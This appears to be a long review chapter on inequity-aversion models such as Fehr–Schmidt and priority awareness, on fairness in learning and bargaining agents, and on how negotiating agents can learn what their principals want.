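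The Fehr–Schmidt formula can explain why someone with a high α pays for such a punishment, but not how the habit of punishing arises or survives. As de Jong and colleagues point out, a player who contributes but leaves the punishing to others earns more than one who does both. If people copy whoever earns most, the punishers disappear, and players who contribute nothing can then take over. Proposed explanations include the value of a good reputation and the freedom to stay out of the game. Fehr and Charness (2024) write in *Social Preferences* that even people with no stake in a deal will pay to punish someone who treated another person unfairly. An agent that takes advantage of one counterpart may therefore meet resistance from others who hear about it.

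### Unequal claims

An even split is a natural standard for anonymous strangers in a laboratory, but many bargains involve people with different needs or claims. To study this, De Jong and colleagues surveyed students and staff at Maastricht University about how they would play the ultimatum game. In some questions, the other player was ten times richer or poorer than the respondent. The average offers across the 160 usable answers were roughly as follows:

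| Other player | Offer when dividing €10 | Offer when dividing €100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally wealthy | 45% | 25% |
| Ten times richer | 30% | 15% |
| Ten times poorer | 65% | 45% |

The respondents gave less to richer partners and would accept less from poorer ones. The Fehr–Schmidt model cannot explain an offer of 65 per cent, because no proposer in it gives away more than half.

De Jong and colleagues therefore proposed a model called priority awareness. Each player i has a priority pᵢ, which is higher for someone with a stronger claim, and a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for how much that priority matters. The model replaces the payoff xᵢ with a perceived payoff,

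x̂ᵢ = (wᵢ/pᵢ) · xᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) · xᵢ

and puts the perceived payoffs into the Fehr–Schmidt formula. If a rich proposer has priority 1, a poor responder has priority 4 and both weights are 1, the two perceive a split of 20–80 as equal. With both weights at 0.5, they perceive 38–62 as equal. The thresholds move as well. With weights of 1, a poor responder with an α of 0.6 would require 60 per cent of the sum. If the priorities were the other way round, a rich responder with the same α would accept about 9 per cent. Each player's weight can vary within a range, and a deal is acceptable if every player has some weight in their range that gives a positive utility.

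The same model fits the vegetable shop survey, in which the most frequent answer placed the robot 0.6 units from point A. De Jong and colleagues set the two groups' payoffs to 3 − a and 1 + a, where a is the distance from A, and use the order probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 as priorities. The perceived payoffs are equal when (3 − a)/0.6 = (1 + a)/0.4, which gives a = 0.6. This match depends on the arbitrary choice to define payoffs as 4 minus the waiting time. If they were 5 minus the waiting time, the model would give 0.4. A designer who turns delays into payoffs therefore has to justify which delay counts as zero payoff.

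The survey used imaginary money, which probably matters most for the large sums. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that in games with real money, the share offered fell only slightly as stakes rose. De Jong and colleagues suggest that this is because researchers ran most high-stakes games in poorer countries. The model also assumes that everyone knows the true priorities. In a real negotiation, a counterpart who expects a discount for being poor has a reason to appear poorer.

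### The dispute over the calibration

Fehr and Schmidt wanted one distribution of α and β to account for several games, and critics questioned how they had chosen it. The economist Avner Shaked circulated a polemical pamphlet in 2005 and detailed his objections in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (Shaked, 2006). Forty per cent of proposers offered half the sum, which shows only that their β is at least 0.5, so any value from 0.5 up to 1 would have fitted their behaviour. Fehr and Schmidt chose 0.6, which also suited the public goods experiment with punishment. For that game they also assumed that people with a high α have a high β, although the ultimatum data contained no information on this.

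Shaked concluded that Fehr and Schmidt's model had no explanatory value beyond its ability to produce many outcomes from different parameters. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used Fehr and Schmidt's work as a case study in calling for stricter standards. They also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had changed the distribution in later papers on contracts, in which 60 per cent of people are selfish and 40 per cent have an α of 2 and a β of 0.6.

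In *On Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied that they had never claimed to have found the only possible distribution. They had called their comparison across games a crude first test, and had chosen values consistent with the evidence. They reduced the four types to two because the contract games were very tedious to solve with four, and they used the same two-type version in all three contract papers. They also argued that a simple theory can reveal a general pattern without describing every individual. For example, the model predicts that contracts with a voluntary bonus outperform contracts with a generous wage paid in advance, whatever the mix of selfish and fair people. In their experiment, the bonus contracts performed better, although the average bonus was 10.4 rather than the predicted 6.2.

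Eckel and Gintis (2010) also defended the model, citing many experiments that support inequality aversion as a motive. Binmore and Shaked responded that neither reply had disputed their facts, and added that they also regard social preferences as real.

The objections don't affect the acceptance thresholds, which follow from the formula whatever the distribution, but they weaken the claim that parameters fitted to one game explain behavior in another. Shaked's point about the link between α and β is irrelevant to the ultimatum game, where a responder's decision on a low offer depends only on α, but it matters in games where the same person must have both a high α and a high β.

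The choice of distribution also changes what an agent should offer. Under the later distribution, 60 per cent of responders accept any positive offer and the rest require at least 40 per cent of the sum. A selfish proposer dividing 100 earns an average of 60 by offering 40, and almost as much by offering close to nothing. Offering a third, which was best under the 1999 distribution, earns an average of only 40. Fehr and Schmidt designed the later distribution for contract games, so this comparison does not test either one, but it shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on a modeller's simplification.

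### Later estimates

Nunnari and Pozzi combined 289 later estimates of the parameters from 40 articles. The weighted averages are 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β, and there is a 95 per cent probability that the true mean of α lies between 0.302 and 0.642. An α of 0.467 gives a two-player threshold of 24 per cent, and the ends of the interval give 19 and 28 per cent.

Estimates vary widely around these averages. About 40 per cent of the α estimates were zero or negative. In studies that estimated both parameters, α exceeded β in only 57 of 140 pairs, so the assumption that people mind being behind (α) more than being ahead (β) often fails. Nunnari and Pozzi also found no clear correlation between α and β. Estimates of α were higher, and those of β lower, in games where people respond to each other than in decisions people make alone. A designer who builds a bargaining agent from surveys of decisions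 people make alone may therefore expect too few refusals.

Evidence is mixed on whether a person's parameters carry over from one game to another. De Jong and colleagues describe a study by Dannenberg and others, who measured participants' inequity aversion in modified ultimatum games and then paired them for a public goods game. The measurements somewhat explained how participants played the second game, especially in pairs of strongly inequity-averse players, and β seemed to matter most. However, when researchers follow the same people through several games, the formula predicts the group's average behaviour better than it predicts individual choices. Fehr and Schmidt report that some participants in their contract experiment paid a bonus on one occasion and none on another for the same effort.

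Fehr and Charness conclude from the wider literature that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference. So the evidence that such preferences exist is much stronger than the evidence for any particular pair of numbers.

### Choosing parameter values for an agent

A designer who uses only the average α discards the information an agent needs most, which is how thresholds vary between people. The average α in the 1999 distribution is 0.85, which gives a threshold of 31.5 per cent. An offer of this size would be slightly too low for the 30 per cent of responders who require a third, and the agent would earn 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 60 if it offered a third.

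When the distribution is uncertain, an agent can choose an offer that does reasonably well under several possible distributions. Offering 40 out of 100 earns 54 under the 1999 distribution and 60 under the later one, while offering 44.4 earns 55.6 under both. Both offers are safer than offering a third.

An agent that plays the same game many times with similar people may not need α. It can record which offers they accept and estimate the acceptance curve directly, without deciding whether refusals come from envy, anger or local custom. The formula becomes useful when the agent faces a larger group or a new set of rules, but the evidence that parameters carry over is weakest in those cases. The designer should therefore test the predicted thresholds on a few real offers before relying on them.

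Designers need to be especially careful when estimating the β of the agent's own principal. Because the formula is linear, it implies that a principal who can divide money freely will keep everything if β is below 0.5 and share equally if it is above. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60 per cent of people in this position gave something, but less than half. A small error in measuring β could therefore make an agent switch from giving nothing to giving half, when its principal wanted neither. Fehr and Schmidt suggest letting the dislike of being ahead grow more than proportionally with the gap, which allows intermediate gifts but gives the designer another parameter to estimate.

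## Building a sense of fairness into learning agents

An agent that learns by trial and error usually uses its own payoff to measure how well each attempt went. In 2008, de Jong and colleagues replaced that payoff with Fehr–Schmidt utility, so that agents would take the others' shares into account while learning what to demand. They tried this in the ultimatum game and the demand game with up to 100 agents.

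### How the agents learn

Each agent runs a continuous action learning automaton, a simple program that picks a number, sees the result and adjusts. Here the number is the amount the agent demands from a sum R. The agent keeps a bell curve of possible demands. The mean μ is its current best guess, and the standard deviation σ determines how widely it experiments. Every round has four steps:

1. Each agent puts forward two demands, its mean μ and a random draw x from its curve.
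2. The game returns payoffs, once for everybody's means and once for everybody's draws.
3. The Fehr–Schmidt formula turns the payoffs into utilities. If any agent's utility is negative, that agent rejects the division and everyone's utility becomes zero.
4. Each agent compares the utility of its draw, u(x), with that of its mean, u(μ), and adjusts its curve.

The adjustments are

μ ← μ + λ · (u(x) − u(μ))/σ · (x − μ)/σ

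σ ← σ + λ · (u(x) − u(μ))/σ · [((x − μ)/σ)² − 1] − λK(σ − σ₀)

The mean moves towards the draw if the draw did better and away from it if the draw did worse. The curve widens when a good draw lies more than one standard deviation from the mean, or a bad draw lies closer than that, because better demands may lie further out. Otherwise it narrows. The learning rate λ is 0.05. The last term, with K set at 0.1, narrows the curve a little each round towards a minimum spread σ₀ of 0.00001. If σ falls below σ₀, σ₀ replaces it in the divisions.

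Suppose an agent with a β of 0.3 has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 2, and draws a demand of 62. If the other player accepts both demands, the agent's utilities are 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 54 and 62 − 0.3 × 24 = 54.8. The mean then rises by 0.05 × 0.4 × 1, to 60.02.

In the ultimatum game, the last player does not learn, so the two-player version has only one learner. The last player receives whatever the others leave and rejects the division if its utility is negative.

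### Why learning fails near the acceptance threshold

With an α of 0.6, the responder accepts no less than 27.3 out of 100. The proposer's utility rises steadily with its demand, peaks at about 59 when it demands 72.7, and drops to zero for any larger demand. Learning automata of this kind reliably find a local optimum only if the feedback changes smoothly, which it does not do here.

One failure occurs when an agent has almost finished learning. Suppose its mean demand is 72.72, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and it draws 72.73. The responder would accept the mean but rejects the draw, so the utilities are 59 and zero. Dividing the difference by 0.01 gives −5,900, which lowers the mean by about 295, to −223. To prevent this, de Jong and colleagues limited (u(x) − u(μ))/σ to values between −1 and 1. The same draw then lowers the mean by only 0.05. Away from the responder's threshold,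 the limit rarely matters. For a proposer who demands more than half, it affects only draws more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, or about one in 80.

The other failure occurs when the responder rejects both demands. Both utilities are then zero, so the agent gets no signal to move its mean and will probably fail again in the next round. De Jong and colleagues therefore gave a draw x below the mean μ a utility of μ − x, which pulls the mean down. This repair builds in the fact that others are more likely to accept a smaller demand, rather than leaving the agent to learn it.

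Neither repair helps agents that start with a division somebody rejects. These agents would otherwise stay at that division, but with the repairs they all learn to demand nothing. De Jong and colleagues therefore started every agent with an even share. For groups of up to ten, they also tried random starting divisions that everyone would accept.

### What the agents learned

In the main experiments, agents with an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.3 divided a reward of 100. Each experiment had 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds. This table shows the average results and how often the agents found a valid division and kept it.

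| Game | Players | Repairs | Average payoffs | Runs that kept a valid division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 2 | No | 72.3 / 27.7 | 100% |
| Demand | 2 | No | 46.5 / 46.6 | 0% |
| Demand | 2 | Yes | 48.2 / 48.2 | 100% |
| Ultimatum | 3 | Yes | 41 / 41 / 18 | 100% |
| Ultimatum | 4 | Yes | 29 / 29 / 29 / 13 | 100% |
| Demand | 3 | Yes | 33.2 / 33.1 / 33.3 | 100% |
| Demand | 10 | Yes | 9.8 each | 100% |

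With 100 agents, an even share is only 1, so the usual adjustments were too large. Agents kept a valid division in 81 per cent of runs of the ultimatum game and about half the runs of the demand game. When de Jong and colleagues divided λ and σ₀ by ten, all 200 runs of each game succeeded.

The two-player ultimatum result matches the formula's prediction, but the proposer's own sense of fairness did not produce it. When the responder could not reject offers, the same agent kept all 100, and it shared equally without the threat of rejection only when β was 0.7. A purely selfish agent would also have learned to keep about 72.7 against this responder.

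In the three-player game, the formula would allow the first agent to keep about 68 and leave the other two with 15.8 each. Instead, the first two agents ended up with 41 each. They started with equal demands and raised them at the same pace until the third agent was about to reject, after which neither could ask for more. With random starting divisions, the first agent averaged 42. De Jong and colleagues regard this restraint as human-like, because few people exploit others to the full, but it came from the way the agents learned together rather than from the fairness formula. The option to reject also made little difference in the demand game, where excessive demands already left everyone with no payoff. Without it, 93 per cent of runs with three or four players still kept a valid division.

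These experiments show that agents can learn the behaviour that a model of people predicts. No people took part, so the experiments do not show whether people would accept the agents' offers. The agents' offer of 27.7 is well below what people usually offer, and under Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution, four in ten responders would refuse it.

All the agents also shared the same α and β. De Jong and colleagues expected different values to give very similar results but did not test this. An agent that kept learning from people's refusals might correct its offers, but no person would play 10,000 rounds with it.

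### Agents that start out selfish

A market open to anyone will include other designers' agents, some of which will pursue only their own payoff. De Jong and Tuyls addressed this in *Human-inspired computational fairness* (2010) by letting agents punish unfair partners and stop dealing with them.

Pairs of neighbours in a network play a public goods game. Each player has 10 units and can put any amount into a pool, which grows by half before the two divide it equally. Each contributed unit therefore returns only 0.75 to the contributor. If one player contributes 5 and the other 3, the first gains 1 and the second gains 3. The more generous player, now 2 units behind, punishes the other with a probability of 2/10, which reduces the other's payoff by 3 units.

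Holding back one more unit saves a player 0.25 but raises the chance of punishment by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.3, so even a selfish player earns more by matching a more generous partner. The chance of punishment has to depend on the size of the gap between the two contributions. If a generous partner always punished a shortfall, a player who contributed 2 would earn more than one who contributed 3, and an agent that learns in small steps would have no reason to raise its contribution.

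In groups of 50 to 500, a third of the agents always contributed 10, a third began at around 7 and a third began at zero. The average contribution rose to about 9, and roughly 75 per cent of neighbouring pairs ended up with similar strategies. That share rose to almost 100 per cent when agents could also drop an unfair partner and link to one of that partner's neighbours. Without agents that always contributed 10, groups settled at 7, the most generous level already common among them.

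The agents that began at zero were selfish only in their opening strategy. They learned by the same rule as the others and punished by the same formula. Agents learned how much to contribute, but they could not learn to avoid the cost of punishing by leaving it to others. The experiment therefore assumes that the habit of punishing survives and does not explain how. De Jong and Tuyls also acknowledge that their approach does not suit every dilemma. In the Traveller's Dilemma, players cannot punish each other, and inequity aversion does not adequately explain what people do.

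### Offers to a group that votes

Some offers need the consent of a committee or a union. Santos, Pacheco and colleagues studied such cases in *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (2019), using an ultimatum game in which several responders vote on an offer and split it equally if it is accepted. They asked 400 people online what they would offer as proposer and the least they would accept as responder, then paid a bonus that depended on how these answers fared in random groups.

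| Responders | Acceptances needed | Average offer to the group | Average minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 27.9% | 17.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| 9 | 1 | 26.5% | 20.2% |
| 9 | 9 | 35.4% | 23.4% |

People offered more when every responder had to agree. Even a selfish proposer has reason to do this, because the offer must then satisfy the most demanding responder, whereas it needs to satisfy only the most tolerant one when a single acceptance is enough. Responders have less reason to change their minimum, because under either rule a vote matters only when it decides between the offer and nothing. The average minimum rose slightly when everyone had to agree, but the difference was statistically significant only in the smaller groups. An agent that bargains with a committee should therefore find out the committee's voting rule as well as what its members want.

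Santos and colleagues then modelled a population of 100 in which players tend to copy those who earn more. Proposers offer nine responders either 60 or 10 per cent, and at least five have to accept. Low offers prevail, but if ten members are programs that always offer 60 per cent and refuse 10 per cent, more than 80 per cent of the population does the same in the long run. Low offers fail more often because the programs refuse them, and there are more fair players to copy. This result comes only from the model, and none of the 400 participants met such a program.

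In that model, the programs were both generous proposers and strict responders. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) separated these roles in a two-player model with 100 simulated people on each side. When people almost always copied higher earners, generous AI proposers did not make either side fairer, while about 58 strict AI responders made both sides fair. Strict responders make low offers unprofitable, but generous proposers pay tolerant responders as much as strict ones, so responders have no reason to become strict.

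An AI proposer that predicted the minimum each responder would accept, and offered half only to those who would refuse less, worked better than either of the other two. It also earned as much as it could from each responder. This strategy spreads fairness because people who accept low offers receive little, and they then copy those who refuse them. Song and colleagues assume that the agent's predictions are always right. If their model is correct, an agent can promote fairness without valuing it, although people who accept low offers earn less until they learn to refuse them.

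### Inequity aversion in longer games

In games that go on for longer than a single offer, players receive rewards at different times, so a comparison of their latest payoffs says little about who is ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore gave each agent j a running score

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

where rⱼ(t) is the reward at time t and γλ is a number below 1 that makes old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, an apple worth 1 point still counts for 0.35 ten steps later. At every step, the agent receives its own reward minus the two Fehr–Schmidt penalties, which it calculates from these scores. Tuyls, one of the authors of the 2008 algorithm, also took part in this work.

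Groups of five agents, each controlled by a neural network, played two video games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean the water supply, which earns them no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them unpicked. Agents that learned only from their own rewards did badly in both.

Aversion to being ahead worked best in Cleanup, where two of the five agents regularly cleaned. Aversion to being behind worked best in Harvest, where an agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. One agent with this aversion was enough to stop the others from overharvesting, although the fines wasted much of what the group gained. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. This supports their explanation that inequality is an early warning of damage that would otherwise appear much later.

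Results were strongest with an α of 5, about ten times Nunnari and Pozzi's average for people, and a β of 0.05, well below their average. Inequity aversion is useful here because it makes a group of agents cooperate, whether or not they resemble people. Agents averse to being ahead were easy to exploit, so most of the group had to share that aversion. Researchers still commonly use the method for comparison, for example in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026).

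Other recent work has dropped the assumption that all agents are alike. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) tested Harvest with five agents that earned 0.5 points per apple and five that earned 1.5. Under the standard formula, the low earners were penalized so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues instead compared agents by where each one's score fell between its own lowest and highest scores so far. They also gave agents with more influence over the game a stronger social preference and let agents share information with others in view. With these changes, both groups harvested and cooperated.

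Like priority awareness, this method rescales payoffs before comparing them, but it can favour the richer person instead of the poorer one. If a poor person has never received more than $10 and a rich person has received up to $100, the method counts $10 for the first and $100 for the second as equal. When de Jong and colleagues surveyed people about dividing money, respondents gave more to the poorer player. The method suits agents that differ in what they can earn, but a bargaining agent that uses it could offer people less because they were disadvantaged in the past.

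These methods also require agents to know each other's rewards, but a bargaining agent rarely knows them. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose let each agent see what the others did but not what they gained. Each agent learned to predict its own rewards and used those predictions to estimate what it would have gained in another agent's place.

In a five-agent version of Cleanup, the most productive agents collected 1,530 apples. They knew the true rewards and valued the others' gains, but the poorest agent received nothing, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that relied on estimates of the rewards collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, but each took roughly a fifth of the apples and did roughly a fifth of the cleaning.

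Inequity-averse agents that knew the true rewards did worse than those that estimated them. Mohamed and colleagues think this is because an agent that has just eaten seems much better off than one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. The estimating agents also forecast future gains, which corrected this mistake. When agents could see only part of the map, however, their forecasts were misleading and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. In another test, two agents valued apples twice as much as the others did, and no method gave them a share that reflected this. Imagining oneself in the other's place works best when both sides want the same things, but many bargains are worthwhile because the two sides want different things.

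### Fairness towards an AI

Researchers who use language models usually try to change an existing model's behaviour instead of designing a new learning rule. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) assigns models greedy, fair or selfless beliefs, and *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trains them further. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Fehr–Schmidt formula for measurement, calculating α from the lowest offer that a model accepts more than half the time.

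Most of this research starts from the way people treat each other, but people may treat an AI differently. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could reach a deal without the third. Players saw each opponent labelled as a human or an AI, but all were people. In mixed groups, those labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less per round. When players labelled as human faced one opponent with each label, their first proposals gave an average of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

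The gap was almost the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, though Godazgar and colleagues could not rule out a modest difference. There was also little sign of the gap shrinking over ten rounds. Principals could therefore lose money because an AI bargains for them. The experiment did not estimate the lowest offers people would accept from an AI, so a designer would have to measure those separately.

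A stronger aversion to being behind would not necessarily protect the principal, because if the agent refuses a low offer in this three-player game, the other two players can agree without it.

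## Finding out what the represented person wants

An agent that knows exactly which offers its counterpart will refuse can still make a deal its principal regrets if it doesn't know what the principal wants. Before it bargains, it needs to know which issues are open, how much each matters relative to the others, and the principal's reservation value. It also needs to know how the principal wants it to treat the other side. In a laboratory trading game, the experimenter provides most of this information by telling each player what every chip is worth. Elsewhere, the agent has to learn it from a person who may never have put numbers on their preferences. Researchers call this elicitation, whether the agent asks questions or observes the person's choices.

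Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) argued in *Computers that negotiate on our behalf* that progress in automated negotiation would depend on researchers advancing three themes together: accurate representation of the user, a long-term perspective, and the user's trust. The themes do depend on each other in practice, since people have little reason to trust an agent that misunderstands them, and an agent that nobody trusts gets few chances to learn what people want.

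### Scoring a deal

Negotiating agents usually score a deal with a weighted sum. Each issue gets a value v between 0, for the worst result under discussion, and 1, for the best. Each issue also has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. With m issues, the utility of a deal is

U = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ

Suppose an agent is renewing a mobile phone contract. The price can range from $20 to $40 a month, and the commitment can last either 24 months or one month. The principal's true weights are 0.5 for price and 0.5 for commitment, but the agent has concluded that price matters most and uses 0.8 and 0.2. The provider offers two contracts.

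| Contract | Value of price | Value of commitment | Agent's score | Principal's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 a month for 24 months | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| $34 a month, one month at a time | 0.3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

The agent accepts the 24-month contract, which is the worse of the two for its principal and may even be worse than no deal. If the principal rates staying with the present contract at 0.5, the deal is below the reservation value, although the agent calculates that it is comfortably above. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (2024) covers methods for planning concessions around a reservation value, but these methods cannot correct this kind of mistake in the figures they start from.

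Some wrong weights do no harm. The two contracts score the same when price has a weight of two thirds, so an agent that set the weight at 0.6 would still have chosen correctly.

Weights are also easy to misread as measures of general importance, but they compare only the ranges under discussion. With equal weights, getting out of the 24-month commitment is worth as much to the principal as a price cut from $40 to $20. If prices ran from $20 to $60 instead, the same preferences would require weights of two thirds for price and one third for commitment. Someone who tells the agent that both matter equally is unlikely to notice that the weights depend on the range. It is better for the agent to ask how much more the principal would pay each month for the freedom to leave. The contracts differ by $10 a month, so any answer above $10 favors the one without the commitment.

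A ranking is easier to ask for but contains less information. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), which studies language-model agents that trade resources, warns the agents that a ranking gives the order of the values but not the size of the differences. If a principal ranks fuel above timber, the agent can safely trade one unit of timber for one of fuel. But it can't tell whether to give three units of timber for two of fuel, which is worthwhile only if a unit of fuel is worth more than one and a half units of timber.

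Another weakness of the weighted sum is that it treats every issue separately. In Anthropic's first staff market, an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one the principal already owned. An agent whose formula gives each snowboard the same value will repeat that mistake, even if the value is exactly right for the first snowboard. A designer can add terms for combinations of issues, but ten issues form 45 pairs, and somebody has to find out the value of each added term.

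An agent can treat its principal's wishes about the counterpart as one more issue in the formula or as a separate rule. Suppose an agent is buying something from its principal's colleague, the price can vary by $100, and the agent gives price a weight of 0.9 and courtesy a weight of 0.1. It will then drop all courtesy to save anything more than about $11. Some principals would accept that trade-off, but one who meant that the agent should never pressure a colleague needs a rule that no saving can override.

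### What a question is worth

Every question an agent asks takes up the principal's attention, and people use agents in large part to save attention. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for AI agents to depend partly on how users trade off better decisions against less effort.

An agent can compare the trouble of asking with what the answer would save. In the phone example, the freedom to leave is worth $5 a month to the principal under the agent's weights and $20 under the true weights. Picking the long contract when the freedom is worth $20 loses the principal $10 a month, and picking the short one when it is worth $5 loses $5. If the agent is 90 per cent sure of the lower figure, the expected loss is $1 a month for the long contract and $4.50 for the short one. The agent would therefore pick the long contract, and the question is worth up to $1 a month, because the answer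 would remove that expected loss. If every available contract had the same commitment, the question would be worth nothing, however strongly the principal felt about being free to leave. Baarslag and colleagues cite a decision model by Baarslag and Kaisers that applies the value of information to eliciting preferences.

This reasoning works only for wishes that the agent has already thought of. *τ-Rec-Books* (2026), a test of agents that recommend books to simulated users, shows how much depends on the others. It keeps each request the same and varies when the user reveals the requirements:

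- When users stated everything at the start, agents succeeded in 97.5 per cent of the tasks that had a solution.
- When agents had to ask for requirements, they succeeded in 75.6 per cent.
- When users never stated some of their requirements, agents succeeded in 28.3 per cent.

Part of the loss came from agents failing to ask questions. When told to ask, every agent reached at least 93 per cent on mixed tasks, where questions could reveal the missing information. Requirements that users never put into words were much harder to discover. An agent can propose a book and learn from the user's refusal. But agents that followed an instruction to propose first did far worse than one that systematically ruled out possible requirements after each rejection. The agents that proposed first did somewhat better when users explained their refusals.

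A bargaining agent that acts alone gets no such refusals from its principal. Before the talks, it could show the principal a few hypothetical deals and ask which ones they would reject. It could also consult the principal during the talks, but this may change how the agent negotiates. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) examines this possibility.

Sometimes the agent cannot find out what a person wants because the person has not yet formed a preference. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct preferences as well as elicit them. In its tests, each simulated user starts with preferences that are not quite specific enough to identify the right item, and these preferences can change during the conversation. An initial questionnaire could not get the full answer from such a user, because the user does not have it yet. Someone renewing a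 phone contract may likewise have no opinion about roaming charges until the agent mentions them.

An agent that helps a person work out what they want can also influence what they want. If the agent asks for the most they would pay, they may settle on a different reservation value than if it had asked what price would be fair. Tests with simulated users are a poor guide to this danger, because the designer decides in advance what those users want and how their wishes can change. Real people also lose patience and contradict themselves. *τ-Rec-Books* lists more burdensome questions, less rigid preferences and user models checked against real people among its next steps.

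### A five-minute chat about books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel to the company's staff market of the previous December, tested a short interview on real people. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked briefly with Claude about what they like to read. Each person's agent, which also ran on Claude, then pitched, haggled and struck deals with the other agents on an open trading floor. The aim was for each employee to go home with a good book to read over the summer.

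The researchers also had each person rank ten books from most to least interesting, and compared this ranking with the one the person's agent produced. Ten books form 45 pairs. Using the five-minute chat, agents agreed with their principals about which book was more interesting in 61 per cent of pairs.

Anthropic calls 61 per cent agreement surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the figure is modest, because random guessing would get about half the pairs right. An agent that knew the right order for ten of the 45 pairs and guessed the other 35 would average 61 per cent.

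A perfect score is probably impossible, since people who ranked the same unread books again a week later might order them differently. Some of the disagreements may also concern books that the person liked almost equally, where a mistake matters little. The percentage counts those mistakes the same as confusing a favourite with a book the person would never open.

The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their participants. Suppose an agent swaps one book for another whenever it ranks the second one higher, and always gets the swap it wants. If it ranks 61 per cent of such pairs correctly, the other 39 per cent of its trades leave the participant with a book they like less. A better interview could lower that percentage in a way that better haggling would not.

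The book recommendation test supports the same conclusion. A structured search of the catalogue raised success by 7.1 percentage points, while success was 69 points higher when the agent heard every requirement than when it never heard some of them.

The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions. An agent's model affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did. A principal with a weaker model is therefore unlikely to make up for it by telling the agent to bargain harder. But a principal also uses words to describe their tastes to the agent, and the re-runs do not suggest that those words matter little.

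Books are a low-stakes product to test this on. Participants lost almost nothing if they got a novel they disliked, so they had little reason to spend more than five minutes explaining what they wanted. People selling a house would presumably give a fuller interview, but they would also have more issues to cover and could lose more by forgetting one.

### The person who writes the instructions

In many products the principal has to write the instructions without an interview, and some people are better at this than others. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra set up an experimental marketplace where people wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated for them as buyers or sellers. They compared the results with those of people negotiating directly in the same setting.

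Imas and colleagues found that outcomes varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people did, although some observers had predicted that agents would make outcomes more alike. When they matched each agent against the agents of different counterparts, results differed systematically depending on who had written the instructions. Who designed the agent mattered as much as the information and code that agents shared, and often more. The writer's gender and personality helped predict the results, even though the agents had no access to either. Sometimes the relationship was the reverse of the one found in negotiations between people.

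This does not contradict Project Swap, in which Anthropic's researchers supplied the instructions themselves and compared the effect of varying them with the effect of changing the model. Imas and colleagues compared instructions that different people wrote on their own, which probably differed in much more than bargaining style.

*Agentic Interactions* uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own objective. This ability varied considerably from person to person, and people's characteristics predicted it. Two principals who want the same thing can therefore get different deals if one explains it better. Some of the differences in deals may be harmless. A seller whose instructions put friendliness first may be content with a lower price, but the price alone does not distinguish this seller from one who wanted more money and wrote a poor prompt.

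An agent that interviews its principal could narrow the gap, because the principal would not have to know in advance what to mention. Testing whether it does would require experiments that measure how satisfied principals are as well as what they were paid.

### What people ask for when they are not at the table

People also ask for different things when someone else will carry out the decision. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2017), in *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*, recruited 145 people online to play the responder in two games, the ultimatum game and the impunity game. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing but the proposer still keeps their share, so refusing is only symbolic. The proposer had 20 tickets for a $30 lottery and always offered two or three. Participants believed the proposer was another person, but it was a computer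 script.

Forty-nine participants answered the offer directly. Another 48 programmed a computer agent by specifying whether it should accept each possible offer, and the remaining 48 gave the same kind of instructions to a human representative. Across the two games, people who answered directly accepted 53 per cent of the unfair offers, compared with 37 per cent for those who used a computer agent and 38 per cent for those who used a human representative.

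Since the human representative had the same effect as the computer, de Melo and colleagues conclude that the cause is the act of giving instructions. They argue that people who have to decide about every possible offer in advance compare the offers and rely on social norms to keep their answers consistent. The result fits Oosterbeek and colleagues' finding that responders are more likely to reject unfair offers when they decide beforehand. However, given the standard errors reported for this experiment, the true difference between answering directly and using an agent could be anywhere from about 2 to 30 points.

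The word "fairness" in the title also needs careful interpretation, because these participants refused unfair treatment of themselves, and in the impunity game their refusal did not reduce anyone else's payoff. An earlier study by the same three researchers, in which people programmed agents to make fairer offers than they made in person, is better evidence of concern for the other side.

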